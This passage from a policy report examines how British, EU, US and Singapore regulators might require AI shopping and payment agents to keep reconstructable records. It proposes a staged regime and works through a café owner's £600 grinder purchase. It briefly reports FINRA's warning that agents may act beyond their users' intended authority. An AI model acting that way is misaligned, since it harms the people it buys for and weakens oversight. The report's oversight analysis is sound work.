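Rules for financial trading are older and more detailed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that European investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records of their activity. Their reports to regulators on each trade also include a code identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. This field has been in daily use since 2018, but agent protocols have no equivalent.

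In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a briefing on algorithmic trading under which firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they get from other companies. Its expectations on governance and explainability also apply to AI. If the same principle applied to shopping, the provider of the café owner's agent couldn't blame a bad purchase on the company whose model it rents.

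American brokers have received advice about AI agents but are under no new duty. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned them that agents may act beyond the authority their users intended, and that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track what agents do and decide. For generative AI more broadly, it also mentioned storing prompts and outputs, and recording which version of a model the firm used and when.

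US banks have less guidance on agentic AI. In April 2026, their regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed for more than a decade. According to Ren and colleagues, the new version describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and excludes both.

None of these texts prescribes a record format for AI agents, and researchers haven't settled on one either. Ren and colleagues surveyed work on AI trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The studies most often recorded the agent's own explanation, which Ren and colleagues treat as a claim to test. Records from outside the agent's control, such as a broker's statement, were among the rarest. For the grinder, the equivalents would be the merchant's receipt and the courier's proof of delivery.

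### What British regulators have said

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules. Firms like this policy but have struggled to apply it to new situations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). On 19 October, the regulator responded with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to have evidence ready of how they meet the FCA's expectations. In practice, this means keeping records, though each firm decides which ones to keep.

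Rusu went further in a speech the same day, published as FCA's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for agentic finance covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. These four areas overlap heavily with the building blocks in the Mills Review. Nobody has to comply with the framework yet.

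A single purchase can concern several regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals with merchants, the FCA with payments, the Information Commission with personal data and Ofcom with online platforms. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published *The future of agentic AI* in March to stimulate debate. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary on that paper, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), highlights the need for agents to produce auditable records and use only the data they need.

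*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the regulators' joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, they followed it with a joint letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. In the letter, they complain that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore, 2026).

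Loosemore, who helped found Britain's Government Digital Service, wants ministers to set separate rules for agents that use public services, before rules written for shopping become the default. This is a good reason to keep any common record small, because a format designed around prices and merchants would suit buying the grinder but not applying for disability benefit.

The FCA published its expectations, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. When a customer's agent contacts a firm, the firm should be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. Albu mentions no specific duty to log any of this, but a firm that kept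 no record of these checks would find it hard to prove it had made them.

Insurance Post's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. A mandate with a £600 maximum is one way to set them.

### Which firms the FCA can reach

The FCA's rules bind only firms that carry on regulated activities. In the grinder purchase, they clearly bind the payment firms. They may also bind the operator of the café owner's agent, because a business described as a technology provider still needs authorisation if its agents start payments or give financial advice. They do not bind the grinder merchant or the seller of the price feed.

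Parliament sets this boundary, and moving it can take years. In his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), then the FCA's chief executive, recalls that "buy now, pay later" credit took about six years to come under the regulator, though the FCA intervened earlier. After the Mills Review, the FCA committed to reviewing the boundary within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. That would be by early January 2027.

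A quicker route, which needs no new law, is through payment firms. Albu reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a wallet that an agent controls. A payment firm could refuse these payments unless the operator agrees to keep certain records. The FCA would then reach the operator through a contract that the payment firm enforces. This wouldn't help if the operator hid its agents.

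The CMA has broader reach among merchants. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are responsible for what their agents do and need processes to monitor them. But consumer law protects people who buy for themselves. The café owner is buying for her business, so she would have to rely mainly on her contract with the merchant.

The position could change. The law firm Burges Salmon says the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a regulatory framework designed for autonomous agents, with "kill switches" to protect markets.

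Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which recommends tying each agent's identity to someone accountable. Its central bank had already proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, and these also cover agents. Neither document specifies how a merchant's agent and a buyer's agent should link their records.

### Who controls the protocols

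Most of the rules that agents follow in practice come from bodies that no financial supervisor runs.

| Where the decisions happen | What it controls | How an authority can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | MCP and A2A | It can propose changes in public, but engineers from large technology companies do most of the steering |
| FIDO Alliance | AP2 | It can join: NIST and Britain's Cabinet Office became its first government members in 2015 |
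| IETF | OAuth, and possibly a future standard based on the proposal for auditing agents | Its staff can submit drafts and argue for them as individuals; there are no formal votes |
| Individual companies | The Agentic Commerce Protocol; Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | It can persuade the company, or regulate it if the law allows |

The US standards agency, NIST, is trying to coordinate some of this work. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In a related paper, NIST asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie their actions to a human's authorisation. Supervisors face the same problems when overseeing agents' transactions.

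NIST doesn't regulate companies, so firms could ignore what it recommends. But much of the world uses its cryptographic standards, even though they are also voluntary for most businesses.

### Influencing a standard without owning it

An authority can encourage companies to follow an outside standard by accepting it as evidence of compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may use another method, but must then show that it works. This approach depends on standards being ready on time. The standards bodies were late, and the missing standards were one of the main reasons for delaying the Act's high-risk duties.

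Requiring an identifier can work faster. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments backed a global code for companies, the legal entity identifier. From January 2018, EU rules barred investment firms from trading for a client company that had no code. Many clients weren't ready, so ESMA allowed six more months for those that had started to apply. Supervisors didn't have to redesign the trading systems, because the rule concerned one field. A similar rule could require every agent operator to put its company code in the mandate.

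Britain used a stronger method for open banking. In 2017, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to create and pay for a body that would write common standards. This gave the regulator a standard without making small firms pay for it. It is much less obvious which companies should pay for a similar body for AI agents.

Card networks could also spread a standard through their contracts. If they required a mandate reference with every declared agent payment, merchants everywhere would have to supply one, including those outside any financial regulator's reach. The networks would then decide what the reference contained, unless a regulator had already specified it.

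### Reconstruction, a common format or live access

The lightest rule would require firms to be able to reconstruct a transaction. Ren and colleagues suggest a suitable test for trading agents. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct one decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the tools the agent called, its output and anything a human did. The law could leave the method to each firm.

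This duty would apply to any protocol, including when an agent shops through an ordinary website, and would still apply when a protocol's version changed. But it wouldn't by itself connect the 2p payment to the £580 one. The law could partly address this by making the café owner's provider responsible for the whole delegation chain, so that the provider would have to obtain records from the sub-agent by contract, though it still couldn't compel the merchant to supply records.

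A firm that can reconstruct a purchase may not be able to explain what went wrong. Ren and colleagues cite a test on jobs that groups of agents had failed, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A legal duty should therefore require the evidence rather than a correct diagnosis within ten days.

A common format would make records from different firms easier to join and compare. It could build on OpenTelemetry, a set of open standards that engineers use to monitor software, which already has conventions for recording agents' steps and tool calls. According to Ren and colleagues, these conventions have no financial content, such as the intent behind an order. A supervisor could ask for an extension that adds a mandate reference, a trace identifier and the time of any cancellation, without changing the existing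 conventions.

Live access would help a supervisor act while a problem is still spreading. The FCA plans to automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Rathi says the FCA already handles a billion rows of data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets.

Besides the security and privacy problems, live access would make it less clear who is responsible for catching faults. Suppose the FCA had a feed from every buying agent and missed an update that made the agents overpay. Customers could reasonably ask why it did nothing, and operators might check their own agents less carefully because the regulator was watching. Automated queries about specific transactions would avoid most of this, since nobody could assume that the regulator had seen the other transactions.

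On present evidence, the duty to reconstruct is the easiest to defend, because its costs are modest and it would reveal how much firms are missing. There is a good case for a common format for a few fields. Nobody has yet shown that live access to agents' records would help detect enough extra harm to justify the risk.

### Objections and replies

Industry's main objection is timing. In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), UK Finance, which represents 300 banks and other financial firms, opposed premature regulation or guidance and asked for proportionate supervision targeted at risk. TheCityUK, another industry body, asked in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* for targeted clarity on how existing rules apply, especially when an unregulated technology company is in the supply chain. Some of its members wanted the FCA to publish non-binding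 examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

A survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA gives this view some support. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as making payments or trades.

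But the survey counted only the firms' own agents. The café owner's agent comes from a technology company and reaches her bank from outside, so a bank with no agents of its own may still have to deal with thousands of other companies' agents. The survey also found that 94% of the firms had AI policies but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, which is a fair reason to doubt that firms will keep adequate records without a rule.

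The protocols are young. A regulator that had copied the May version of the IETF proposal into law would have had an outdated rule by September. It could avoid this by specifying what information to record, such as "the time at which the merchant learned of a cancellation", and letting standards bodies decide how to format it. Rathi argues more broadly that some areas will still need detailed rules but that traditional rule-making won't work in others.

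Cost is a bigger problem for small firms because much of it is fixed. Suppose a common format costs an operator £20,000 to build and £5,000 a year to run. In the first year, a start-up that handles 10,000 purchases would pay £2.50 per purchase, while a large company that handles 10 million would pay a quarter of a penny. Small firms have told the DRCF that they already find data protection rules time-consuming, and a duty to keep more records would make those rules harder to apply.

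Regulators could publish free software that produces the records, or let small operators use an outside recording service. Regulators could also exempt small operators, but then a dealer with 3,000 agents would have a reason to spread them among exempt operators. It would be safer to excuse small operators from regular reports but still require them to keep records of mandates and cancellations.

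Large companies could also gain by writing the standard. If engineers from a dominant platform propose a field that its own product already produces, its competitors have to catch up. But without a public standard, the same platform could impose its private one. Lewis Silkin interprets the regulators' March paper as presenting open protocols such as MCP and A2A as a way to reduce such lock-in. Large companies' advantage would shrink further if anyone could propose changes and test their software for free.

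National rules may conflict even when governments want the same thing. In 2009, the G20 countries agreed that firms should report trades in privately negotiated derivatives. Each authority then wrote its own format, and international bodies didn't publish common identifiers and data definitions until 2017 and 2018. The EU and Britain brought their revised formats into force in 2024, 15 years after the G20 agreement. Agent operators could face the same problem if Britain, the EU and Singapore each define "mandate" differently. A short international core with optional national fields would help if governments agreed on the core before building on it.

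**Mission creep** is harder to answer, because no technical design can bind a future government. Records that a supervisor collects to check purchases would also interest tax inspectors, the police and immigration officials. The law could limit the permitted uses, require a log of every search and make the duty expire unless Parliament renewed it. But Parliament could later remove these safeguards, so the most reliable protection is not to collect the café owner's instructions.

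PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* quotes Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, as saying of his own industry, "Protocols don't solve for misaligned incentives and bad actors." A trace identifier likewise won't stop a provider from favouring merchants that pay it, but it could help someone prove that the provider did so, which would make penalties possible.

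### A staged introduction for the grinder purchase

A regulator doesn't have to choose one option for good. It could begin with the duty to reconstruct and add more only if the results justified it. Here is how that might work in Britain, with thresholds that are only suggestions:

| Stage | Duty | Who has it | Which purchases | What would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep | Keep mandates, delegations, cancellations and receipts for six years; rebuild a purchase within ten business days | The payment firms; the operator of the owner's agent | Mandates with a limit above £100 | Most failed attempts involve records that exist but don't join |
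| 2. Link | Put the trace identifier, mandate reference and operator's company code in every record | The same firms; the sub-agent's operator; merchants that sell to declared agents | The same | A trial shows that regular reports catch many more breaches than requests do |
| 3. Report | Send a short daily report with codes instead of names | Operators and merchants with more than a million agent purchases a year | All purchases, with tiny payments added up by seller | Delays in the reports cost customers more than faster access would |
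| 4. Query | Answer automated queries within minutes, with a chance to object first | The largest operators | Only those in a specific investigation | None; the power lapses after three years unless Parliament renews it |

The threshold applies to the mandate's limit, not to each payment. The café owner's mandate allows £600, so the duty covers the whole job, including the 2p for the price feed. The duty would also cover each of the dealer's 3,000 agents, because a mandate to buy even one grinder is well above £100. To discourage people from splitting a £600 mandate into seven small ones, the operator could add up each principal's mandates over 30 days.

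The £100 figure has a precedent in Britain, where a credit card issuer generally shares the merchant's liability for a faulty purchase above that price. Issuers therefore already have a reason to want the evidence.

In the first stage, the FCA could impose the duty directly on payment firms. These firms would pass it on by contract to the operator of the owner's agent, unless the review of the FCA's boundary brought such operators under FCA rules. That operator would have to get the delegation record and the receipt for the 2p from the sub-agent. The merchant would have no new duty yet.

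After a year, the FCA could pick 300 purchases at random and ask the firms to reconstruct them. Suppose they manage 210, or 70%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The next step depends on why the other 90 failed. If the firms had the records in 60 of those cases but couldn't connect them, a common identifier might raise the success rate to 90%, and the second stage would be worth its cost. If the records were missing in 60 cases, a new format wouldn't help, and the FCA should enforce the duty it already has. If the firms could reconstruct 285 of the 300, individual complaints would be little reason to go further.

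Extending the duty to merchants would probably require legislation or new card network rules. The second stage should therefore start with merchants that want agents' business. They could receive something in return, such as protection from customers who falsely deny authorising an order.

The evidence for regular reports should come from a trial. Suppose investigators who can only send requests find 30 of 100 planted breaches, and a separate team with daily reports finds 70. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, which would make a strong case for regular reports. If the teams instead found 50 and 55, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the FCA should not spend the money on them.

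For live queries, the regulator should estimate what delay costs. Suppose a faulty update makes agents overpay by £3 on each of the 48,200 grinders they buy in a month. Customers would lose about £4,800 a day, or nearly £29,000 before anyone could notice if reports took six days to arrive. One such incident wouldn't justify paying for a secure connection to every large operator. If the same update affected a thousand products on a similar scale, the six days would cost customers £29 million, and faster access to the operators involved would be much easier to justify.
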